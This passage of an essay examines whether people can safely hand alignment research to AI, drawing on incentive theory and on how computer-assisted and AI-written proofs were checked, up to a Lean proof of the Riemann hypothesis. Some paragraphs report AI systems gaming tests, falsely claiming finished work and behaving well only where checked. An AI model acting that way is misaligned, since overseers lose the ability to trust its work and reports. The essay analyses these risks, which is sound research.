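Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work at the time, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation. He called this "a very general principle" and said that it holds for alignment research too. If so, people could hand much of the research to AI systems and keep the easier job of judging it. The first AI systems to do this research wouldn't have to solve every alignment problem, he said, only make more progress than people can. But he left open how much easier evaluation is without real-world feedback, for instance when judging code without being allowed to run it.

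The alignment researcher John Wentworth denies that checking is, as a general principle, easier than producing. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

This is less of a problem for delegation than it seems. A customer who asks for a program that stops, and gets one they can't understand, can ask for a simpler one or for a proof that it stops, so they don't need a procedure that works on every program. This is the idea behind certifying algorithms.

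Wentworth's stronger point is that a supplier who is rewarded for passing the check may look for work that passes without being good, including work with flaws the customer doesn't know to look for. One answer is to have a second AI system look for the flaws, as in debate. If it points out a specific security hole, the customer can usually confirm it, have it fixed and ask again. But when it reports that no holes are left, the customer again has an answer that is hard to check.

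Defenders of delegation also point out that if people can't judge alignment proposals, human researchers couldn't persuade others to adopt good ones either. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), notes that readers usually have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to get things right. They may lack that evidence about an AI system, so they need to be better at judging the work itself.

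Much of the disagreement goes away once one asks what kind of research is involved. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. In "number go up" research, evaluators mainly check whether a score improved, such as a measure of how well a model predicts text. In normal science, which for him includes mathematics, they rely on experiments or formal methods. In *conceptual research*, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue. He classifies research by how people can check it, not by how original it is. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

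He thinks that much of alignment research is normal science, which people can probably evaluate about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. He is less hopeful about conceptual work, such as setting overall strategy and deciding which dangers to worry about. Experts in conceptual fields have a poor record of reaching agreement, and alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is any good. Leike's principle is therefore most secure for research that can rely on experiments or proofs, and Wentworth's objection is strongest for research that has neither.

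Carlsmith hopes automated experimental work will help with the rest. For example, researchers could plant errors in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues are more cautious, because even an experiment that seems clear-cut involves judgements about which behaviour to look for and how to interpret it. People may discover a mistaken judgement only after a developer has released a dangerous system.

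#### What the process adds

Carlsmith illustrates the value of process evidence with a detective who hears a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi. The detective believes it partly because this suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

One source of such evidence for AI systems is how they behave on easier problems. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. This reasoning fails if the system deliberately behaves well on the levels people can check. Bowkis and colleagues observe that even with an honest system, nobody can directly measure whether the skill carried over to work that nobody can evaluate.

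A process audit can therefore reduce the difficulty by revealing an omitted experiment or an assumption that ten studies share, but it can't supply the missing standard. Two experts who disagree about whether a safety strategy is sound may read the full record of how an AI system arrived at it and disagree about the steps too.

### Rewards for what can be measured

Organisations have long had to manage work they can't fully judge. In 1979 the management scholar William Ouchi asked whether an organisation can measure a job's results and whether it knows which steps lead to good ones. The answers give a grid of four cases, each with his example.

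| | The steps to a good result are known | The steps are not known |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are measurable** | Apollo Moon programme: control results or behaviour | Fashion boutique: control results |
| **Results are hard to measure** | Tin can plant: control behaviour | Research laboratory: neither works well |

A boutique owner can't write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but can count how many each buyer had to mark down. At a tin can plant, a supervisor who sees every machine and worker follow the right steps knows the cans are good without inspecting them. The value of a laboratory's discoveries may not be clear for decades, and nobody can write down the steps that lead to one. Ouchi thought that such organisations rely on choosing people carefully and training them to share the organisation's values, which he called *clan* control. *Organizational Controls and Performance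 Outcomes* (Sihag and Rijsdijk, 2018) still uses his division into outcome, behaviour and clan control.

The Apollo case is a warning against choosing an output check just because one is available. NASA could measure whether the capsule returned safely, but a bad result would have come too late to help, so it had hundreds of ground controllers follow every step.

The grid also suggests that process audits will work poorly when people don't know what the right steps are. Behaviour control works in the can plant because people there know them. An auditor who reads an AI system's record of a research project may see everything the system did without knowing whether it took the right steps.

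Ouchi's grid treats a job as one task, but most jobs combine things that are easy to measure with things that aren't. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyze how this affects incentives in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In one of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. In the model, the builder will put in a certain amount of effort for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the owner can ask for a sensible balance. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, the builder puts all the effort into speed, because each hour moved there from detail earns more money for no extra effort. If a house finished without any care is worthless to the owner, the owner does best to offer no bonus for speed.

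That result relies on strong assumptions, namely that the builder doesn't care which task gets the effort and that the unmeasured part is essential. Their teaching example needs less. Suppose a school can test basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. Whether a bonus for test results makes sense depends on the sign of

*B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂,

where *B*₁ is the value of an extra hour on basic skills, *B*₂ is the value of an extra hour on the untested ones, and *s* is the number of untested hours that each extra tested hour displaces. If the values are 3 and 8 and each extra hour displaces half an hour, the sum is 3 − 4 = −1, and the bonus does harm even if the tests are perfectly accurate. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, *s* is negative and the case for a bonus gets stronger. Incentives can also corrupt the measure itself. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina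 improved her performance rating by giving students the answers to a statewide test.

An AI system has no wages and doesn't get tired, so the model doesn't carry over directly. But training also strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when people train a system on human approval, the errors that survive will mostly be those reviewers miss. They also cite developers' own tests of two models from the first half of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples.

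A process audit reduces the incentive problem by checking more of the work, but workers can still neglect whatever it doesn't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of factory workers paid by the piece. Quality suffers if the factory measures only quantity, and if it also inspects quality, the workers may stop looking after the machines. Once pay depends on the audit, passing it becomes another measured task.

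They suggest two remedies that don't require measuring everything. One is to give the easily measured tasks to one person, who can have strong incentives, and the rest to another, who gets a fixed wage. The other is to restrict what workers can do, which is most useful when their performance is hard to assess. For example, an AI agent factoring RSA-896 on a machine with no network connection can't use a stranger's computers without permission, however strongly its training rewarded finding the factors.

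## Case record: how computer-assisted proofs came to be accepted, 1976 to 2021

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that no mathematician could check by reading it, because a computer had done much of the work. Others had to judge the result by how Appel and Haken had reached it. The same problem came up in 1988 with a question about finite geometry, and in 1998 with one about stacking balls. In these three cases, it took between 16 and 32 years to produce a formal proof or a set of certificates that doubters could rely on instead.

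### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border differ. To prove this, suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible. Every smaller map then needs at most four. If our map has a region with three neighbours, we can shrink that region to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the region back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it, so the map didn't need five. A smallest counterexample therefore can't contain a region with three neighbours. Mathematicians call a pattern like this *reducible*.

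A list of patterns is *unavoidable* if every map contains at least one of them. An unavoidable list of reducible patterns would prove the four colour theorem, because a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of the patterns, and no smallest counterexample can contain a reducible pattern. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours, and in 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that all such regions are reducible. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five neighbours.

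Appel and Haken got around that case by using larger clusters of regions, which gave them a list of 1,834 patterns, and their computer showed that each one is reducible. A cluster has a ring of up to 14 regions around it, and a ring of 14 has 199,291 essentially different colourings. In the simplest cases, the program had to show that each colouring either extends to the cluster or can be changed into one that does by swapping pairs of colours in parts of the map. The computation took more than a month, as Duede and Davey note in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024).

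Appel and Haken showed by hand that the list is unavoidable. They gave each region a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours, so a region with five neighbours got +1 and one with eight got −2. In the maps that matter, where exactly three regions meet at every corner, the charges always add up to 12. They then moved charge between nearby regions by fixed rules. This keeps the total at 12, so some region must end up with a positive charge. They showed that every way this can happen involves a pattern on the list. The details filled more than 400 pages of microfiche.

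Doubters could not repeat the computer's work by hand, but other people reran it with different programs and got the same answers. The serious error was in the part done by hand. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, found it in 1981 when he checked about 40% of that part for his master's thesis. Appel and Haken corrected it, and in 1989 they published a revised proof as a book, which also fixed errors that others had found.

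Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas also tried to read Appel and Haken's proof, but soon gave up and produced their own. Their 1997 proof uses the same strategy with only 633 patterns, and 32 rules for moving charge instead of over 300. A computer could check the charge argument as well, in minutes, whereas a person would need months. The code was also short enough to read. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) gives its length as less than 3,000 lines of C.

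A reader still had to trust that those lines worked as intended. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research, working with Benjamin Werner, removed the need for that trust with a formal proof in Coq. He rewrote the programs in Coq's own language and proved that every pattern they classify as reducible is reducible. Coq then ran them as part of checking the proof. A reader now has to trust Coq's kernel, the computer it runs on, and Gonthier's statement of the theorem, including his definition of a map.

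### Is a computer proof an experiment?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. In his view a proof has to be *surveyable*, so that a mathematician can go through all of it. Nobody could do that with the four-colour proof, so people who believed the theorem were also relying on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. We learn whether that premise is true from experience with machines, so Tymoczko concluded that our knowledge of the theorem is empirical, like knowledge gained from a laboratory instrument.

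Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that this knowledge is empirical, but replied that mathematics had in some sense always been empirical, so Appel and Haken's proof was nothing new. Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's conclusion. As Duede and Davey explain his argument, a mathematician halfway through a proof often relies on remembering that they have already proved some lemma. The lemma rests on the argument they remember, and they don't first test their memory or infer the lemma from how good their memory is. Burge thought that a program carrying out reasoning its authors understand works in the same way, so they may believe its output unless they have some reason to think it went wrong.

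The program showed that the patterns were reducible. Duede and Davey, who side with Burge, instead describe it as checking that 1,834 maps can be coloured with four colours, which would have been much easier and wouldn't have proved the theorem. Burge's argument still applies, because Appel and Haken understood the reducibility test too.

Surveyability has since lost some of its appeal. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, has no doubt that the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples is a mathematical proof, although people can only ever look at tiny parts of it. He adds that they can choose which parts to look at, which may give them some confidence in the rest.

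Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a different objection, also in 1979. They were criticising attempts to prove programs correct, but their argument applies to any long formal proof. They said that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, argued about it, simplified it and used the theorem elsewhere, rather than by following a chain of formal steps. This process gives people many chances to find mistakes. They saw little reason to trust proofs about programs, which they thought were too long and dull for anyone to treat this way.

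The history of the four-colour theorem partly supports them. Schmidt found an error by reading the proof, and Robertson and his colleagues improved the proof by simplifying it. But Kempe's mistake survived eleven years of the same social process, and Gonthier's proof doesn't need many readers, because Coq checks every step. People do need to scrutinise Coq's kernel and the statement of the theorem, but both are far shorter than the proof, and anyone who uses Coq for other work has a reason to care whether the kernel is sound.

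### The projective plane of order 10

In a projective plane, any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. The smallest has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. A plane of *order n* has *n*² + *n* + 1 points and the same number of lines, with *n* + 1 points on each line. Planes of orders 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 exist, and a theorem from 1949 rules out order 6 but doesn't settle order 10. A plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line.

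Clement Lam of Concordia University in Montreal and his colleagues searched for a projective plane of order 10 during the 1980s. If they had found one, they could have published it as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each line and a column for each point. A short program could then have confirmed that each of the 6,105 pairs of lines meets exactly once. According to *computer proofs*, an online post from the time, Lam had hoped for this outcome because it would have been easy to check, but the search found that no such plane exists.

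Filling in such a table by trial and error would take far too long, so the search relied on theory from around 1970. Add some of the rows together, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and the result is another string of 111 zeros and ones. Let *w*ₖ be the number of different strings with exactly *k* ones that one can make in this way. Bright (2025), in *The Projective Plane That Wasn't There*, gives the equation that these numbers would have to satisfy:

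*w*₁₉ = 24,675 + 141*w*₁₂ − 27*w*₁₅ + 7*w*₁₆.

Four computer searches found that all four of these numbers would have to be zero. The equation would then read 0 = 24,675, so no plane of order 10 exists. Bright estimates that on a VAX, a common computer of the period, the searches would have taken about 4,400 hours for 12 ones, 2 for 15, 3,200 for 16 and 320,000 for 19. Lam's team ran much of the search for 19 on a Cray supercomputer. They worked out about 640,000 ways to fill in the first 19 columns of the table's upper part, then had the program try to extend each one.

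The run finished on November 11, 1988. A week later, a check of the records showed that the program had not finished searching one of these starting arrangements because a data structure was too small. The team split it into about 200 smaller cases and finished them on November 29, when a journalist from *Science* was already asking about the result. When they read the tape with the full statistics, they found a second arrangement with the same problem, which they didn't finish until January. If nobody had looked at the records, the program would still have reported finding no plane.

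#### Lam's estimate of the errors

In *Is This Really the End?*, a chapter of his account of the search, Lam called the outcome "only an experimental result" and said it badly needed independent verification. The Cray was known to change bits in its memory at random about once per 1,000 hours. Lam therefore expected two or three such errors during the run, any of which could have deleted a branch of the search without anyone noticing. His team had found one error by chance, when a colleague reran the last 1,000 arrangements after a hardware fault and the statistics for one of them changed.

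He argued that these errors were very unlikely to have made the search miss a plane. The program handled each of roughly half a million arrangements separately, so a random error had about a one in half a million chance of affecting any particular one. If a plane existed, it would contain 24,675 strings with 19 ones, and each would give an arrangement from which the program could rebuild the plane. In the worst case, all 24,675 would be equivalent, and only one arrangement in the search would lead to the plane. Three errors would then have about a six in a million chance of affecting that arrangement. If two or more arrangements led to the plane, the chance of errors affecting all of them would be much smaller.

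This deals with random faults but not with bugs. A programming mistake that discarded one route to the plane could easily have discarded all of them. Lam knew that such mistakes are easy to make, and his team had compared two different programs on selected cases but could not do so for the whole search.

#### Later searches

In 2011 D. J. Roy repeated the search in a master's thesis at Carleton University and also found no plane. *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (Bright, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) then translated the search for 19 ones into logical formulas for SAT solvers, which wrote out checkable proofs as they had for the Pythagorean triples. The proofs take up about 110 tebibytes. The main solver needed about 15,000 processor-hours to find them, and checking them took about 33,000.

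The new search confirmed that there is no plane, but it also revealed that something had gone wrong in both earlier searches. Lam's team had reported 639,624 starting arrangements, and Bright and colleagues found 639,075. The totals differ by less than 0.1%, but only because larger differences in individual cases mostly cancel out. The counts disagree in 8 of the 45 cases into which Lam had divided the search. In seven of these, Lam's team reported a total of 2,631 too many arrangements, which would only have wasted time. In the eighth, they reported 5,958 instead of 8,040. If the program searched only the arrangements they reported, it skipped 2,082 places where a plane could have been.

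Roy's total matched neither of the others. His search also supposedly ruled out a certain 51-column piece of a plane, but the SAT solver found one, as Bright reports in *Can We Trust the Machine?* (2026). Nobody knows what caused these discrepancies, because the code and data from both searches are gone.

So two separate searches had reached the right answer despite errors in at least some of their reported results. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because a search that misses cases will usually still report that it found nothing. Two faulty searches can therefore easily produce the same negative result.

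The certificates show that the formulas have no solution, but they don't yet amount to a formal proof, because a reader still has to trust the scripts that turned the geometry into formulas, along with some theoretical results from 1974. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020), which covers the search for codewords with 16 ones, suggests deriving the formulas formally from the definition of a projective plane. In August 2026 Bright said he still hoped this would happen eventually.

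### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used for stacking cannonballs, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. Mathematicians had reason to be careful, because Wu-Yi Hsiang, a Berkeley professor, had claimed a proof around 1990 and Hales had rebutted it with counterexamples.

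Hales and Ferguson first reduced the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and those close to it. They described how the nearby balls are arranged by a graph, with a point for each ball and an edge between balls that are near each other. Any counterexample to the conjecture would give a graph with a long list of special properties, which they called *tame*. Three sets of computations did the rest:

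- One program listed the tame graphs, and the list had over 5,000 entries.
- Others tried to rule out each graph by writing the conditions on its distances and angles as linear inequalities and showing that these have no solution. This took around 100,000 separate problems.
- Others proved about a thousand more complicated inequalities needed throughout the argument.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees, and much of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar in Budapest. The referees found every specific claim they tested to be essentially correct and became strongly convinced that the approach worked. But they could not certify the whole proof, and *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2022) reports that they eventually "became exhausted and quit".

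The programs were a large part of the difficulty. Hales and colleagues counted over 50,000 lines of code for Hales's calculations and 137,000 for Ferguson's, though much of Ferguson's code was copied. The calculations involved thousands of runs over four years, and some results were hard to find afterwards. In at least 400 places, Hales's code changed how the processor rounded numbers, and each change affected every later calculation. The referees only glanced at the 2,000 lines of Java that listed the tame graphs.

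The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared in another journal the following year. The editors also issued a policy for such papers, stating that the computer part "may not be checked line-by-line" and that reviewers will instead examine what the authors did to avoid errors. They adopted this process audit because checking the output was too hard. Hales and Ferguson had already taken such a precaution, each writing their own programs for the inequalities and using them to look for bugs in the other's.

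#### Flyspeck

Hales was frustrated by the delay and wanted to bypass the referees. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to prove the conjecture formally. It took a large international group an estimated 20 person-years, and they did most of the work in HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long. The group finished in 2014. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), their official account, appeared in a journal in 2017 after three more years of refereeing.

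For the linear inequalities, the group used certificates. Take a small system from their paper, slightly shortened:

*x* − 1.42*y* ≤ 3.15, *x* + *y* ≤ 6, *x* ≥ 5.

Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the *y* terms and leaves 2.42*x* ≤ 11.67, so *x* is less than 4.83, which contradicts *x* ≥ 5. The certificate is the multiplier 1.42. An ordinary solver can look for such numbers, and bugs in the solver don't matter because HOL Light repeats the arithmetic itself. HOL Light checked all 43,078 systems in the new version of the proof in about 15 hours.

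An unverified program also does the searching for the harder inequalities. Suppose we want to show that *x*² − 3*x* is negative for every *x* from 1 to 2. Over this range *x*² is at most 4 and 3*x* is at least 3, which only shows that the difference is at most 1. But if we split the range at 1.5, the difference is at most 2.25 − 3 = −0.75 in the first half and 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 in the second. The search program decides where to split, and HOL Light confirms the bound on each piece. The actual inequalities have up to six variables and needed more refined bounds. Checking them took about 5,000 processor-hours, and a second run on other computers gave identical results.

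The tame graphs needed another approach, since a list of graphs can't show whether any are missing. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rewrote the Java program in a second proof assistant, Isabelle, and proved that it finds every tame graph. They confirmed that the original list was complete, though nearly half the graphs on it were unnecessary.

#### The errors Flyspeck found

Hales and colleagues report correcting hundreds of small errors. One correction to the published text changes 0.2274 to 0.02274. The most significant error was a gap in the hardest part of the written argument, and repairing it took about 13 pages. They also found a bug in the Java program that listed the graphs. The faulty lines never ran during the original proof, but they caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs.

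None of this made the conjecture false, but the group can't say whether any errors remain in the 1998 proof, because they didn't formalise that proof. Hales had rewritten it around a better way of dividing up space, which Christian Marchal introduced in 2007, and he had replaced the entire collection of inequalities. For someone who wants to know whether Kepler was right, this makes no difference. They can read the formal statement, which concerns balls of radius 1. For any arrangement of them there is a constant *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, the number of balls with centres less than *r* from the origin is at most

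π*r*³/√18 + *cr*².

The first term is the density Kepler gave, and the second allows for edge effects, which matter less as *r* grows.

The theorem about tame graphs was proved in Isabelle, and Hales copied its statement by hand into HOL Light, where the rest of the proof assumes it. This copy also needs to be checked, and Hales calls it "the weakest link" in the project. Twelve specialist referees could not fully verify the original proof, but any trained user of both systems could check the copied statement, because doing so takes care but no knowledge of sphere packing.

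### From the search program to the checker

| Result | Announced | Published in full | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | 1977 (1 year) | 2005 (29 years) |
| No projective plane of order 10 | 1988 | 1989 (1 year) | None by August 2026; certificates for the largest search in 2020 (32 years) |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 2006 (8 years) | 2014 (16 years) |

In all three cases, people eventually no longer had to trust the search program. They got certificates that a simpler program could check for the projective plane and the linear inequalities, and they proved the search program itself correct for the four-colour theorem and the tame graphs. Hales found the second route painful. The code he had to verify had gone from Java through ML and Isabelle to HOL Light. He advises against ever verifying code that wasn't written with verification in mind, which is a good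 reason to prefer certificates where they exist.

Certificates and formal proofs reduced how much a reader has to trust, but they did not make checking quick. The certificates for the projective plane took more than twice as long to check as to find, and HOL Light does arithmetic much more slowly than the original programs.

Mathematicians generally accepted these results before a machine had checked them. Journals published the first two within about a year. *Machine-Assisted Proofs ICM 2018 Panel* (Davenport, Poonen and colleagues, 2018) quotes *Mathematical Reviews* as saying that nobody had managed to check all the details of the Kepler proof, but that most of the community assumed it was correct. Mathematicians relied mostly on evidence about the process, such as agreement between separate programs and the care the authors had taken. Formal proofs and certificates came later and gave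 the remaining doubters better evidence.

That early confidence was justified, since all three results are true. But we can't infer from three famous results how often an ordinary computer-assisted result is wrong. They attracted years of scrutiny, and 20 years of work on one theorem is more than almost any other will get. On the 2018 panel, the number theorist James Maynard said that some computations in his own proofs were not rigorous and were very hard to referee. The three cases are better evidence of what scrutiny finds. Each time, people who looked closely found mistakes that earlier checks had missed, both in the programs and in the parts done by hand.

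All of these programs carried out methods that their authors understood. Duede and Davey consider a producer that nobody understands, such as a large language model. They argue that if the model outputs only the claim that a theorem is true, its track record can give us inductive grounds for believing the theorem but not mathematical knowledge. They compare this case to Burge's example of a genius whose explanations nobody can follow. But if the model also writes out a formal proof, and a checker goes through it step by step as a person would, we can know the theorem by reason alone, even if the proof is too long to read and we still don't understand the model. This requires the checker to be *transparent*, meaning that we understand exactly what it does.

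Lam's search suggests that transparency is not enough in practice. His team understood their method, so the program was transparent in roughly this sense, but its counts still came out wrong. Duede and Davey allow for this, since they hold that we may trust a transparent program only until we have a reason to doubt it. Lam had a reason from the start, because he expected two or three memory errors. A proof checker has further advantages that don't depend on whether the knowledge it gives us is empirical. It is small, people test it on many other proofs, and anyone who distrusts it can write their own and run it on the same certificate. Nobody can do that with Lam's search, because it left no certificate.

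## Case record: how AI-found mathematics was accepted in 2026

In 2026 AI systems settled three famous problems, and mathematicians accepted each answer in a different way. They confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculation, accepted a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture after reading it, and used programs to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read.

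### Calculating and reading

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that a map given by polynomials can be undone by another polynomial map whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. This determinant is a formula built from derivatives that measures how much a map stretches area near each point. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes it.

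By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, a reader needs only the map's formulas and two different points that it sends to the same place. The reader computes the Jacobian determinant to confirm that it is a nonzero constant, then confirms that the two points have the same image, which means the map has no inverse. Both checks are necessary. For example, the map from (*x*, *y*) to (*x*², *y*) sends (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to the same point, but it isn't a counterexample because its determinant, 2*x*, isn't constant. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the new example is extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute force.

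The unit distance conjecture doesn't allow such a short check. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, and larger grids have just under 2*n*. Other arrangements do somewhat better, but Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than *n*. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, it should stay below *n* raised to that exponent once *n* is large enough. No single arrangement can refute this, because the conjecture allows exceptions for small *n*. A disproof needs an argument that arbitrarily large arrangements have more pairs than *n* raised to some fixed exponent above 1.

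An internal OpenAI model found a proof in May 2026, and The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified it. This was still an output check, since they could judge the argument without knowing how the model had found it. But only specialists could do the check, so everyone else had to rely on their competence. Specialists had missed the error in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years. Lean's news page lists a formal proof of the OpenAI model's result, 1.2 million lines long and written with people in the loop, among the events of July 2026.

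### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The zeta function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and it has a natural extension to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would give the best possible control over how far the count of primes strays from its expected value. Thousands of published results assume that he was right.

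On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and the analogous statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the note came with 175,187 Lean files instead of a paper. The files contain about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

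Anthropic had gone public the day before, and the timing made some people suspicious. With an ordinary paper, that would have been a reason to wait for the referees, but the Lean files let outsiders run the checks themselves without trusting Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic.

They also had a procedure ready. Eight days earlier, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

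The first question already had an answer. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described. The statement is that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes 1 because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and the mathematical zeta function has none at 1. Experts had vetted this statement before there was a proof, so Alpöge and Claude could not have chosen it to suit their proof.

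#### The checks

Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted results as they came in, and his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the times. He first compiled the archive. Compiling makes Lean fill in whatever the source leaves implicit and pass the resulting proofs to the kernel. All 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on 20 November.

A file can compile and still prove the wrong thing. If someone had supplied a doctored Mathlib that defined zeta as the constant 1, zeta would have no zeros and the hypothesis would be trivially true. Sutherland therefore compared the library with the official copy, and all 8,322 Mathlib files and the 378 others that Mathlib depends on matched byte for byte.

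Lean also lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry", or assume any statement by declaring it an axiom. Both appear when Lean lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. Alpöge's archive has five main theorems, one for the Riemann hypothesis and four for the generalised version. The list for each contained only Lean's three standard axioms.

To check that the theorems were the right ones, volunteers wrote a separate "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states all five without proof. Two programs, Comparator and con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorems match those statements exactly.

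Compiling Lean source can run code its author wrote, and that code might interfere with the checks. So the volunteers exported the finished proof as 61.6 gigabytes of plain data and ran kernels on the export. They also rebuilt the archive in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine. Maier reports that the rebuild produced exactly the same export.

The remaining risk was a kernel bug, and people had found several of those earlier in the year. Lean's own kernel replayed every module and accepted them all. An independent kernel called nanoda accepted the export in 28 minutes. Another, lean4lean, accepted every file, though five of them hit its step limit and passed only after Sutherland raised the limit. Con-leche, a kernel Breitner had only just created (*Riemann con leche*, 2026), accepted the export in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. It comes with a formal proof that it can't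 accept a false proof. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one of the constructions in the proof.

At 13:55 UTC on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They listed Buzzard's four criteria and said the proof met all of them. By then, dozens of people had compiled the archive and obtained the same export.

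Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the model that helped write the proof also helped test it. But he published the export, the logs and the commands, and anyone with a large enough machine can repeat the quickest check in under four minutes.

#### The unfinished runs

According to Maier, two jobs were still running on the morning of 22 November: the check of the full export by Lean's default kernel and its "paranoid" variant, and the kernel stages of the main Comparator run. The joint statement had already listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that accepted the exported proof, so the two accounts are not quite consistent.

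On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran the whole procedure on it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that Comparator's paranoid mode finished the next day after five hours, with all six kernels accepting the proof. He had to run it without the sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. A theorem needs only one valid proof, so this settles the Riemann hypothesis regardless of how the slower runs on the original proof turned out.

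### One day instead of decades

Formal proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture came 29 and 16 years after the original proofs, whereas the endorsement of Alpöge's proof took one day. Most of the difference comes from when each period starts. Hales's group wrote their formal proof of the Kepler conjecture after the original was public, but Alpöge and Claude finished theirs before they told anyone. The one day in November therefore covers only the checking, and the checkers already had an agreed statement and several kernels.

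A better comparison is the 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the same day. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that readers using AI models had found problems in it. Masullo's draft was far shorter and he could explain it, but the unreadable proof was much easier to use for deciding whether the hypothesis is true.

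Bad writing makes reading an even less reliable check. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers at once, more than half of them without Lean code at the time, and withdrew three within days over a misplaced minus sign. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that several papers in his field were too vague to count as proofs, so he couldn't point to a specific flaw in them.

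### What acceptance left out

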